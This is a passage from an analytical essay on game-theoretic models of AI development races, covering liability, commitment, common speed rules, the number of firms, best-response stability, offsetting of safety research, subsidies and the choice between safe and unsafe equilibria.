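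Liability is limited because a firm can't pay more than it has. If a disaster does damage worth a hundred times the firm's assets, the owners bear only a hundredth of the loss and have no financial reason to consider the rest. After the worst disasters, there may be no court to award damages. Liability therefore works better for accidents that a firm can survive, unless regulators make firms pay for risk before anything goes wrong.

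### When rivals slow down too

A unilateral deviation holds rivals' choices fixed, but a firm that publicly announced a safer policy might hope its rivals would respond. In the running example, full safety halves A's payoff if B does not respond. But if A could bind itself to full safety before B chose, B's best response would be a safety level of 0.82. A's payoff would then rise from 0.25 to 0.333, B's would rise to 0.544, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 12% (author's calculation).

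When A invests more in safety, B becomes more likely to win. B then has more to lose from causing a disaster, so it gives up part of this advantage to invest more in safety too.

A's commitment has to be binding, because once B was at 0.82, A could raise its payoff from 0.333 to 0.427 by dropping to about 0.70. If B expected this, it would not choose 0.82. Each firm would also rather respond to a commitment than make one, since the firm that responds gets the larger payoff, so both could wait for the other to commit first.

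Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include commitment devices among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris (2026), their model implies that a firm that convincingly commits to slower, safer development should cause its competitors to slow down too, and that everyone can end up better off. Restraint by one firm therefore doesn't always hurt that firm, but this exception requires rivals to see the commitment, believe it and have time to react. Other outcomes are possible if firms can later reward or punish one another, depending on how well they can monitor each other.

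A common rule doesn't depend on how rivals choose to respond. If it holds both firms in the running example at full safety, each keeps an even chance of winning and has an expected payoff of 0.5. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that this could explain why firms sometimes ask for regulation of their own industry. An executive who lobbies for safety rules while racing to beat rivals may be sincere about both.

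### The price of a month's delay

Gan models the contest, the shared hazard and rivals' responses together. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research, devotes 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. When each lab puts 50% into capability research, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

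Slower development gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. Gan calls the net benefit "the value of a month", meaning how much accumulated hazard falls for each additional month of delay when all labs slow down together.

If there is no catastrophe, each lab has a business worth 1 and one lab also wins a prize worth 3, so three labs that are level in the race each expect 1 + 3/3 = 2. Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5% of its expected payoff. The lab also gains 0.25% because it discounts the payoff for one month less, which brings the total gain to about 2.75% (author's calculation from Gan's inputs).

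But a delay by one lab removes only a third of the hazard that the same delay by all three would remove. For the lab to accept a month's delay, the value of a month must therefore be at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Gan calls this the hurdle. For N labs, the equilibrium condition is

value of a month = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. At this κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

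The hurdle of 8.3% a month consists of 0.25 percentage points from discounting, 0.5 from the hazard externality and 7.5 from the contest. Under a common rule, all labs arrive together, so no lab improves its odds by rushing, and the rule reflects the hazard to all of them. That leaves only discounting, so the hurdle falls to 0.25% a month.

In Gan's calculations, the common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If one lab adopts the same research share alone, the chance falls only to 57%. Gan also tries less severe limits:

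| Share of computing power for capability research | Rivals' share if one lab adopts the limit | Risk if one lab adopts it | Risk if all labs adopt it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one lab shows restraint alone, most of the benefit comes from its own reduction in hazard. If its rivals stayed at 50% research, a cut to 0.06% would still lower the risk to about 61%, so their response lowers it by only another 4 points (author's calculation).

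The 6% figure depends on a shared pace so slow that the labs almost stop capability research and the takeoff period lasts 69 months instead of 18. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best rule leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. That is still lower than one lab can achieve alone, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 57% and 6%.

When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Near the equilibrium, they slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of each lab's existing business, where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is less. One lab's restraint raises its rivals' chances of winning, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe and so a reason to slow down. With three or more evenly matched labs, it also makes each month of head start more useful to them, which is a reason to speed up. The first effect is stronger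 if the prize is large enough. With two labs, N(N − 2) is 0, so the rival slows down for any prize. With four, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than eight times each business (author's calculation). Gan's main case, with three labs and a prize worth three times each business, is exactly on the boundary. The rivals in that case don't respond to a tiny change, but they do slow down after a large one.

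The contest makes up most of the hurdle, but its share of the extra risk depends on which cause is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each lab count in full the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard it creates will take a given risk for a third of the reward, so the contest and the undercounting amplify each other.

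Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's hurdle, down from 33 times. A common rule now cuts the risk from 25% to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% of that gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if he removes it second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality explains the larger part at this level of risk.

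Gan makes clear that these figures are illustrative. The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research and sets κ to match. He therefore derives the contest's 7.5 points from an assumed pace, not from market measurements. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality alone push labs past 50% research, so the contest isn't needed to explain the assumed pace. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5% to 10%, but he argues that the probability for a takeoff at full speed should be higher than a general estimate.

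In his model, satisfying the equation for the hurdle isn't enough to establish an equilibrium. With a 9-month takeoff, a value of κ that satisfies the equation at 50% research puts each lab at a minimum of its payoff. A lab there would gain from a small move in either direction, and would gain most by almost stopping or by racing at the maximum of 95%.

A common rule has to limit speed as well as raise safety spending. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight but doesn't restrict speed. Gan argues that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by hurrying. If every lab in his model raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall to 53.6%, compared with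 4.1% if a common rule also governed speed. Common safety spending would still reduce the risk slightly more than if one lab alone almost stopped its capability research.

Gan finds that labs would choose the coordinated pace without a speed limit if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all would share the benefits and the hazard of each advance. But labs that published late or kept some research private would regain a reason to race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, whom publication would help.

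### The number of firms

Labs in Gan's model, like the firms in the running example, race harder as their number grows. With two labs, each puts 11% of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the figures are 50% and 75%. With four or five, each lab reaches the maximum of 95%, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. Slowing down slightly is no longer almost harmless to a lab at that maximum, because it would go faster if it could.

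These figures assume that adding labs doesn't increase the industry's total hazard at a given pace. If each new lab brings its own hazard, research shares can fall as labs enter, because each lab's share of the responsibility no longer shrinks. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five labs.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, so a new firm adds no computing power or staff to the industry. Splitting the pool among more firms still increases both total speed and the chance that AGI, once it arrives, brings doom. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until the market reaches a critical size. Beyond that size, they expect to lose from achieving it but race anyway, since dropping out wouldn't protect them.

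Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at this critical size. UChicago Harris explains that in a market with few firms, more resources can let developers spend more on both safety and capability. Limiting computing power in such a market could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda, one of the paper's authors, suggests that governments might both limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

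Polborn, another of its authors, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors in an earlier paper of his. In that model, two developers are more dangerous than one, but each additional rival makes the safest equilibrium safer. Suppose that the prize is worth a tenth as much to a player as avoiding catastrophe, and that risk rises in proportion to strength. With α = 3, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 6.7% for two players and 4.5% for five. With α = 30, it is 42% for two and 32% for five (author's calculations from Polborn's formula). Even players who fear disaster far more than they want the prize can therefore take large risks when α is high, because a small advantage is then likely to decide the contest.

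The models give different results because they make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In the running example, only the winner can, so a firm with many rivals is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, any player can cause a catastrophe, and the harm to that player is the same however many rivals it has. Adding rivals therefore leaves each player just as afraid of catastrophe, but makes a little extra strength less likely to win the contest. The result requires that no player values victory more than it fears catastrophe, which seems reasonable if catastrophe means death.

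Polborn also finds that the most reckless player, the one that values the prize most, alone determines which levels of restriction can be an equilibrium. The others match it, because restricting themselves more than the least restricted player would lower their chances of winning without reducing the risk. An agreement among the careful players would therefore achieve nothing unless the most reckless one joined. Replacing a careful player with an even more careful one would also achieve nothing.

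The disagreement matters for competition policy. Merging five firms into two should reduce the danger according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but could increase it in Polborn's earlier model. Merging them into one would end the race in either model but create a monopoly.

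## Feedback that returns firms to the equilibrium

When both firms in the running example are at 0.5, neither gains by moving alone, which is all a Nash equilibrium requires. They might not return to 0.5 if something pushed them away, such as a scare that made both more careful for a year. Whether they return depends on how each firm adjusts when its current choice is no longer its best, so an equilibrium can be stable under one adjustment rule and unstable under another.

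### Answering the rival's last choice

The oldest rule is best-response dynamics. In each round, every firm assumes its rivals will repeat what they did in the previous round and picks its best response. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) traces the rule to Cournot's 1838 study of markets with few sellers.

If firm B is at 0.5 or below, A's best response is at least as high as B's level. A's payoff in that range is s(1 + b − s)²/2, where s is A's safety level and b is B's. This is highest when 1 + b − s equals 2s, which gives

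A's best response = (1 + B's level)/3

If B's level is above 0.5, A's best response is below it and follows a slightly more complicated formula. The table shows what happens when both firms start at full safety or both start with no precautions, and each then responds to the other's last choice (author's calculations).

| Round | Both start at 1 | Both start at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
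| 2 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Both sequences approach 0.5, but the one from below gets there faster. Each round removes two-thirds of the gap when the firms start too low, but only about 40% when they start too high. If a scare lifts both firms to 0.6, they are still at 0.54 two rounds later, whereas firms that slip to 0.4 are back at 0.49. The difference arises because close races are the most common, so the first small move away from a rival's level has the largest effect. A firm that undercuts its rival gains less from each further cut and stops early, while a firm that rises above its rival loses less from each further increase and goes further.

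A disturbance to one firm passes back and forth between the two firms. Suppose A jumps to 1 while B stays at 0.5. In the next round, A returns to 0.5, its best response to B's 0.5, while B moves to 0.82 in response to A's jump. Then B returns to 0.5 and A moves to 0.70, and so on, with the disturbance shrinking each round.

### Why the ratchet stops

Armstrong and colleagues describe the decline from high safety as a ratchet. If a race takes some time, each team cuts its precautions a little in response to cuts by the others, until they reach a Nash equilibrium that may be very dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues calculate this equilibrium directly and describe the steps towards it only in words.

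Unlike a real ratchet, this one reverses if firms go too far. The table shows how firm A's payoff changes if A moves by 0.05 from a level that both firms share (author's calculations).

| Level of both firms | A cuts by 0.05 | A raises by 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | +0.012 | −0.016 |
| 0.6 | +0.002 | −0.007 |
| 0.5 | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| 0.4 | −0.008 | +0.003 |

A cut of 0.05 wins A about the same number of extra races at every safety level in the table, and the cost of the cut also stays the same. But a win is worth less when the shared level is lower, so the gain from the cut shrinks as the firms lower their safety, until it no longer covers the cost.

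With n firms, a firm stops gaining from cuts to safety at the equilibrium level, which is µ/(en) in the earlier notation. Competition drives safety close to 0 only when capability hardly matters compared with caution, because µ is then close to 0.

Firms that can move only in steps of 0.05 stop slightly early. Firms moving down stop at 0.55, because another full step would leave them slightly worse off, and firms moving up stop at 0.5 (author's calculation). Real safety policies probably change in much larger steps, so a company's history may affect where it ends up.

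### Complements and substitutes

Safety levels are strategic complements if a firm raises its own level when a rival raises theirs, and strategic substitutes if the firm lowers its own level instead. Milgrom and Roberts credit the term "strategic complements" to Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, who introduced it in 1985 for games in which best responses slope upwards.

In the running example, safety levels are complements. Suppose A cuts its level from 0.5 to 0.4, which makes each of its wins 20% less likely to succeed. The cut raises A's chance of winning by 44% if B's level is 0, by 19% if it is 0.5, and by only 5% if it is 1 (author's calculation). A careful rival is already easy to beat, so A gains little from extra speed.

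When firms' safety levels are complements, their responses to each other amplify the effect of any lasting change in incentives. Under the liability rule from the last section, damages worth a quarter of the prize raise the equilibrium from 0.5 to 0.7. Each firm first moves to 0.63, in response to a rival still at 0.5, and further responses then raise the level through 0.68 and 0.69 towards 0.7. If a court later abolished the damages, the levels would fall through 0.62 and 0.57 back towards 0.5 (author's calculations). A one-off burst of safety spending fades in the same way if firms' incentives haven't changed.

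Precautions are substitutes when one party's prevent some of the accidents that another's would have prevented. In Tsoy's model, businesses that use a language model do less safety training when its supplier does more, because both kinds of training reduce the same accidents. The supplier and its customers aren't rivals in a race, but rivals exposed to a shared disaster could respond in the same way if one firm's precautions protected the others. In a race between labs, whether one lab's precautions lead another to take more or fewer can depend on the size of the prize, as in Gan's model.

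### How strongly firms respond, and how many there are

An equilibrium can be unstable if firms react too strongly. Suppose that n identical firms each respond to every rival with slope b, changing their own level by b times any change in the rival's. If all the firms start x above the equilibrium, each has n − 1 rivals that are x too high, so in the next round each is (n − 1)bx away from the equilibrium.

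Now suppose one firm is x too high, another is x too low and the rest are in place. For the rest, the two errors cancel out, so they don't move. The high firm responds only to the low one and ends up at −bx, while the low firm ends up at +bx. Any small disturbance is a combination of these two patterns. The firms therefore return to the equilibrium if

−1 < b < 1 and −1 < (n − 1)b < 1

The conditions are identical for two firms, but the condition on (n − 1)b is stricter for three or more. The running example easily satisfies them, since its slope at the equilibrium is 1/3 when the rival moves down and 0.6 when the rival moves up.

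Cournot's market fails the test when it has too many sellers. With the prices and costs used earlier, a seller's best response is (1 − the other sellers' total output)/2. The slope b is therefore −1/2, and (n − 1)b is −1/2 for two sellers, −1 for three and −3/2 for four. Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) credit Theocharis with the first study of this question, published in 1960. He showed that Cournot's equilibrium is stable with two sellers, that output oscillates around it with three, and that it is unstable with four or more.

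The oscillation is easy to reproduce. Two sellers who each produce 0.40, when the equilibrium is 0.333, then produce 0.30, 0.35 and 0.325, and settle towards the equilibrium. Three sellers who start at 0.30, when the equilibrium is 0.25, alternate between 0.20 and 0.30 forever. Four sellers who start at 0.21, when the equilibrium is 0.20, move to 0.185, 0.223 and 0.166. Their swings grow until all four alternate between producing 0.5 each and producing nothing, because output can't be negative (author's calculations). None of the four could gain by being the only one to leave the equilibrium, yet a small error by all of them drives them away from it.

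This result depends heavily on all the sellers correcting fully and at the same time. If each of the four sellers moved only halfway to its best response in each round, output would settle at the equilibrium. It would also settle if the sellers took turns, however many there were (author's calculation). *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) lets firms switch between Cournot's short-sighted rule and better-informed ones, and recovers Theocharis's threshold of three as a special case. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) finds that when firms differ in how they decide, adding competitors can even widen the range of conditions under which the equilibrium is stable.

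Adding firms to the running example lowers the equilibrium without making it unstable. With three firms, the equilibrium is 0.33, and firms that start at full safety approach it through 0.69, 0.52, 0.43 and 0.38. With any larger number of firms, if all of a firm's rivals move a small, equal distance from the equilibrium, the firm moves at most half as far (author's calculations). The firms don't overshoot the equilibrium because safety levels are complements here. A technology race would swing as Cournot's four sellers do only if safety levels were substitutes, each firm reacted strongly to its rivals, and all firms reacted at the same time. Companies take months to hire safety staff or change a release policy, so this kind of instability seems unlikely to be the main danger.

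### When the sequences from top and bottom meet

Best-response dynamics is a crude description of how firms think. Milgrom and Roberts complain that it attributes "extreme foolishness" to the players, whose forecasts can be predictably wrong round after round without their noticing. In the running example, as investment falls from 1, each firm expects its rival to keep its investment unchanged and is wrong in the same direction every time. A firm that saw this pattern would surely start to anticipate the next cut.

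They show that in games with complements, the conclusion holds without the crude rule. In the running example, the two sequences in the earlier table match the limits that firms reach by reasoning about each other's best responses: 0.33 to 0.82, then 0.44 to 0.70, and so on. The sequences are therefore upper and lower limits that move closer together with each step.

Every Nash equilibrium lies between the ceiling and the floor. The two sequences converge to the highest and lowest equilibria in the game. If they meet, as they do at 0.5, there is only one equilibrium.

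The ceiling and floor also confine firms that learn by other rules. Milgrom and Roberts require only that each firm eventually stops making choices that are unjustified given the range of its rivals' recent behaviour. Best-response dynamics, Bayesian learning (firms update probabilities as evidence arrives) and fictitious play (a firm expects rivals to choose each option as often as they have in the past) all meet this requirement. Chen and Gazzale (2004) describe the stability of these games as robust for this reason. When the ceiling and floor meet, all such firms end up at the same equilibrium from any starting point.

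The theorem applies only if, at every combination of levels, a firm finds it more profitable to raise its own level as its rivals raise theirs. The running example violates this condition at some combinations. Taking the logarithm of each payoff makes the condition hold for any number of firms (author's calculation), without changing which choice is best. Milgrom and Roberts use the same method on a model of patent races that Reinganum published in 1981.

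They also apply the theorem to an arms race. Two countries each gain from having more weapons than the other, and each gains more from an extra weapon when its enemy has more. The build-up still ends at a single stable equilibrium, because each increase in the pace of building costs more than the last, while the advantage from one extra weapon at parity stays the same. Both countries may have preferred to stop much earlier.

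The theorem is less useful when the ceiling and floor settle far apart, because the firms then have at least two equilibria and a disturbance could move them from one to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han find such a case in a simplified version of their game, where an unstable mixture separates two stable outcomes. If the firms' choices are substitutes, the theorem still covers two firms, because reversing the order of one firm's choices turns substitutes into complements. This doesn't work with three or more firms, which is when Cournot's market stops converging to equilibrium.

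### Safety gains that firms spend on speed

Feedback that restores a safety level can also cancel an improvement in safety. Suppose researchers in the running example discover a technique that adds 0.1 to any winner's chance of success without slowing the firm down. If the firms kept their safety levels at 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 40%. But winning is now worth more, while cutting precautions reduces the winner's chance of success by no more than before, so each firm lowers its safety level to 0.4 to go faster. The chance of disaster returns to 50%, and neither firm is better off, since both have sped up by the same amount.

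A different technique might make each precaution 20% more effective, so that a level of 0.5 gives a 60% chance of success. Winning is again worth more, but cutting precautions now adds more risk in the same proportion, so the firms stay at 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 40% (author's calculations). Safety research can be wasted or fully effective in the same race, depending on whether it replaces the firms' own precautions or makes them work better. The feedback can also help. If the technology turned out to be 0.1 more dangerous than expected, firms would raise their levels to 0.6 and keep the risk at 50%.

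Most real cases probably involve partial offsetting. Gan's labs, for example, respond to a required increase in safety spending by doing more capability research, but risk still falls.

Jensen and colleagues study offsetting through the price of computing power. Cheaper computing lets a firm buy more safety and more performance, and higher performance can make a system harder to keep safe. They take this trade-off from a 2021 paper by Trager and others. A self-driving mode that works on city streets as well as highways, for instance, does more for its owner but costs more to make equally safe. In their model,

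odds of causing no disaster = constant × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

performance = constant × (computing power for performance)^β

Here α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to computing power, and θ measures how much harder it is to stay safe as performance rises. If a firm multiplies both kinds of computing power by c, its odds of causing no disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ).

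Take α = β = 0.5 and a firm with a 90% chance of causing no disaster, which is odds of 9 to 1. If it quadruples its computing power for both purposes, its chance rises to 92.7% when θ is 0.5 and falls to 86.4% when θ is 1.5 (author's calculation). Jensen and colleagues find that the same comparison decides what happens in equilibrium between identical firms. Dearer computing makes the race safer if θ is greater than α/β, and more dangerous if it is less. (Their introduction states the condition the other way round, but their formula and worked example support this version.)

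They find each equilibrium with a computer program that runs best-response dynamics until nothing changes. They note that this process is not guaranteed to settle, although it works well in practice. They test their claims on a large set of parameter values instead of proving them, so exceptions are possible.

To tax or subsidise computing to improve safety, a government would need to know θ, but there is little evidence about it. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and others in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly as the models grew. This is relevant to how α compares with β, but a chatbot's polite refusals are weak evidence about the cost of preventing a catastrophe.

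### Leads that grow and leads that shrink

So far, the firms have been equally capable. A firm that gets ahead may earn more revenue, spend it on faster development and get further ahead. *Investment and market dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) analyzes when this happens in markets where firms invest repeatedly in lower costs or better products. A leader sells more, so it gains more from the same improvement. Cutting the cost of each unit by $1 is worth $10 million to a firm that sells 10 million units and $1 million to one that sells 1 million. When the leader invests, the laggard expects to sell less, so it invests less. In the model, leaders therefore invest more than laggards if investment doesn't cost leaders much more and firms are either short-sighted or commit to their plans in advance.

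Several forces work against the leader. It may run out of easy improvements, and a firm with an inferior product may gain more from a breakthrough. Firms that look far enough ahead can also behave differently. Athey and Schmutzler give examples from semiconductors, mainframe computers and aircraft of lagging firms that invested heavily and took the lead.

Their model has no disasters, but in the running example a leader can also use its advantage to invest more in safety. Suppose A starts with a head start of 0.2 in capability. In the new equilibrium, A's safety level is 0.60 and B's is 0.47. Because A gives up more speed for safety than B does, its lead shrinks to about a third of the original head start. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 46%. With a head start of 0.5, the safety levels are 0.76 and 0.42, and the chance of disaster is 36% (author's calculations).

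Suppose the firms run a series of such races for successive products, and each spends its expected winnings on speed in the next race. If every 0.1 of extra winnings buys a head start of 0.1, A's lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.13 and then to 0.09. If it buys a head start of 0.2, the lead grows from 0.20 to 0.27, 0.37 and 0.50. At 0.15, a small lead stays about the same (author's calculations, with invented rates of reinvestment). In each race, the firms' responses to each other still pull their safety levels towards an equilibrium, even when the gap between the firms is growing, but reinvestment moves that equilibrium from one race to the next.

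Fudenberg and Koh describe a stronger force for closing gaps. In a pattern of behaviour they call the pacing profile, the firm that is behind always races. The leader develops up to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. It gives up its lead because going further would increase a danger that both firms share.

Making a race closer can make it less safe. Jensen and colleagues find that when θ is high, a moderate subsidy that brings a weaker firm level with a stronger one encourages both to cut corners, and subsidising the stronger firm is better for safety. When θ is low and any firm can cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker firm is better, because a firm that falls further behind skimps on safety to stay in contention. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the stronger firm is better for almost any θ,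 including slightly negative values.

A large enough subsidy to one firm can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because rivals stop competing seriously and the favoured firm can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can do harm, because the favoured firm uses its cheap computing to compete harder. The result for large subsidies assumes that the firm wants only to win. If it values better performance for its own sake, or wants the technology sooner, it may keep racing even without serious rivals.

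Giving the money to the firm that worries most about safety is not a reliable alternative. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one firm thinks safety is far easier to achieve than the other does, subsidising the more worried firm is better. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, subsidising that firm often makes the race more dangerous. If the firms differ in how much they would lose from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the one that would lose less, because the other will compromise less on safety to compete, even without help.

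## Races with a safe and an unsafe equilibrium

The running example has only one equilibrium, so the firms return to 0.5 after any disturbance. Other races have two, one in which every firm is safe and one in which none is, and a large enough disturbance can move the firms from one to the other. Most models of such races allow each firm just two choices, safe and unsafe.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

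Arguments about risky races often use two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. In both, each firm does better when both are safe than when both are unsafe, and a firm with an unsafe rival does best by being unsafe too. The games differ in a firm's best response to a safe rival. In a prisoner's dilemma, the best response is still to be unsafe, so the only equilibrium is for both firms to be unsafe. In an assurance game, the best response is to be safe, so both safe and both unsafe are equilibria. The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone.

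The running example can turn into either game if each firm may choose only 1 or one lower level (author's calculations).

| Lower level | Both at 1 | Lower against 1 | Both at lower level | 1 against lower | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.544 | 0.408 | 0.333 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.125 | Assurance game |

When the only alternative to full safety is 0.5, a firm with a fully safe rival prefers to stay fully safe, because it would lose more from spoiled victories than it would gain from speed. But if firms can choose any level, each first cuts to 0.82, and further cuts bring safety down to 0.5. A model with two choices can therefore have a safe equilibrium that disappears when firms can make small cuts. Such models are best suited to all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to build a system at all.

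An observer can tell a prisoner's dilemma from a race that also has a safe equilibrium by watching what a firm does once it can verify that its rival is safe and will remain so. If the firm stays unsafe, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Seeing both firms act unsafely isn't enough to tell the games apart, because that is an equilibrium in both. Promises of restraint don't help either, because firms have a reason to make them in both games.

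The expiry of a common safety rule would provide a similar test. In a prisoner's dilemma, firms become unsafe again when the rule ends, so keeping them safe requires permanent enforcement. In an assurance game, they can stay safe without the rule as long as each expects the other to, so a temporary rule could have a permanent effect.

### How the risk changes the game

The laboratory game of Fernández Domingos and Han can be either of these, depending on the risk. It lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. In each round, a safe firm earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe firm earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. The firm that has gone furthest at the end wins a prize of 100, which the two split if they tie. Only a winning or tied firm can suffer a setback, which wipes out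 everything the firm has earned. The probability of a setback is p, the maximum private risk, multiplied by the share of the firm's moves that were unsafe.

Suppose each firm picks safe or unsafe and sticks to it. Two safe firms tie, and each expects 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds. An unsafe firm always beats a safe one, so it expects 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 if no setback occurs. The full payoffs are as follows.

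| Firm's choice, rival's choice | Payoff | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, safe | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe, unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe, safe | 121.6(1 − p) | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe, unsafe | 68(1 − p) | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

It is an equilibrium for both firms to be safe if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), which means p ≥ 0.515. It is an equilibrium for both to be unsafe if 68(1 − p) ≥ 5.4, which means p ≤ 0.921. When p is between these values, both outcomes are equilibria and the race is an assurance game.

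When p is below 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both firms to be unsafe. This isn't always a prisoner's dilemma, because when p is below about 0.132, two unsafe firms earn more than two safe ones. When p is above 0.921, each firm does best by being safe, whatever its rival does.

Both firms being unsafe is an equilibrium even at p = 0.9. A firm that switched to safe alone would avoid the setback but would be certain to lose the race, and a certain 5.4 is worth less than a 10% chance of keeping 68.

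### Risk dominance and the tipping share

In an assurance game, a firm's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to choose safety. In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as a way of choosing between two equilibria. In a symmetric game with two choices, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does better against a rival who is equally likely to make either choice.

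Against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe firm expects a payoff of (59 + 5.4)/2 = 32.2, and an unsafe firm expects 94.8(1 − p). Safety is therefore risk-dominant when p is above about 0.66 (author's calculation). When p is between 0.515 and 0.66, both firms would prefer the safe equilibrium, but a firm with no idea what its rival will do should be unsafe.

The tipping share is the share of safe firms above which safety pays better than unsafe development. Suppose each firm races against a random member of a large population in which a share x is safe. Safety pays 59x + 5.4(1 − x), and unsafe development pays (1 − p)(121.6x + 68(1 − x)). Setting the two equal gives

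tipping share = (68(1 − p) − 5.4)/(53.6p)

This share is about 68% at p = 0.6, 40% at p = 0.7 and 3% at p = 0.9 (author's calculations). For a single pair of firms, the share can be read as a probability, so at p = 0.6 a firm should be safe only if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will be. A choice is risk-dominant when it needs less than 50% confidence that the rival will choose the same.

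Replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary biology, describes how a population moves towards one equilibrium or the other. Firms copy strategies that earn more than the average, so the share of safe firms changes at the rate

x(1 − x) × (payoff from safety − payoff from unsafe development)

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when all firms are alike, because they then have no other strategy to copy. At p = 0.6, the payoff to safe firms exceeds the payoff to unsafe firms by 32.16x − 21.8. If 70% of firms are safe, they earn slightly more than the others, so their share grows and their advantage widens until every firm is safe. If only 65% are safe, unsafe firms earn more and the safe share falls to zero. At the tipping share, both choices pay the same and the share stays constant, but any small disturbance leads to either all firms being safe or all being unsafe (author's calculations).

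Suppose every firm is unsafe when the risk p is 0.6, and p then rises to 0.9. About 3% of firms switching to safety would be enough to make the rest switch too. If p later fell back to 0.6, the population would stay safe unless about a third of firms became unsafe at once.

In a small industry, a single firm's conduct can decide which equilibrium the others reach. With three firms, the safe share can't be 68%, and if each firm races against one of its two rivals at random, it faces a safe rival with probability 0, 50% or 100%. At p = 0.6, one unsafe firm would therefore make the other two switch to unsafe, while at p = 0.9 one firm committed to safety would make the other two switch to safe (author's calculation).

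### A firm that cheats once

These results assume that a firm is always safe or always unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's last move; one starts safe and the other starts unsafe. With these added, always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they study. A firm that starts unsafe and then copies its always-safe rival finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even at p = 0.9, its risk of a setback is only about 12%, and its expected payoff is about 97 instead of 59 (author's calculation).

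At p = 0.1 and 0.6, both firms are unsafe from the start in every equilibrium. At 0.9, the only equilibrium is for both to start safe and then copy each other, which keeps both safe. Against an unsafe rival, a firm using this strategy falls half a step behind after the first round and never catches up, so it never risks a setback. It earns about 16.6, while an unsafe firm earns 6.8 against the same rival (author's calculation). This advantage comes from the rule that only winners suffer setbacks, since staying behind would offer no protection if losers ran the same risk.

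In the running example, the safe equilibrium at p = 0.6 therefore depends on firms being unable to make small cuts to safety. If a tiny lead wins everything and one shortcut adds little risk, an agreement to be mostly safe is not enough to sustain that equilibrium.

### Short races and long races

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, study a similar game in a population of 100 firms that imitate each other imperfectly. Firm A copies firm B's strategy with probability

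1/(1 + e^(−β(B's payoff − A's payoff)))

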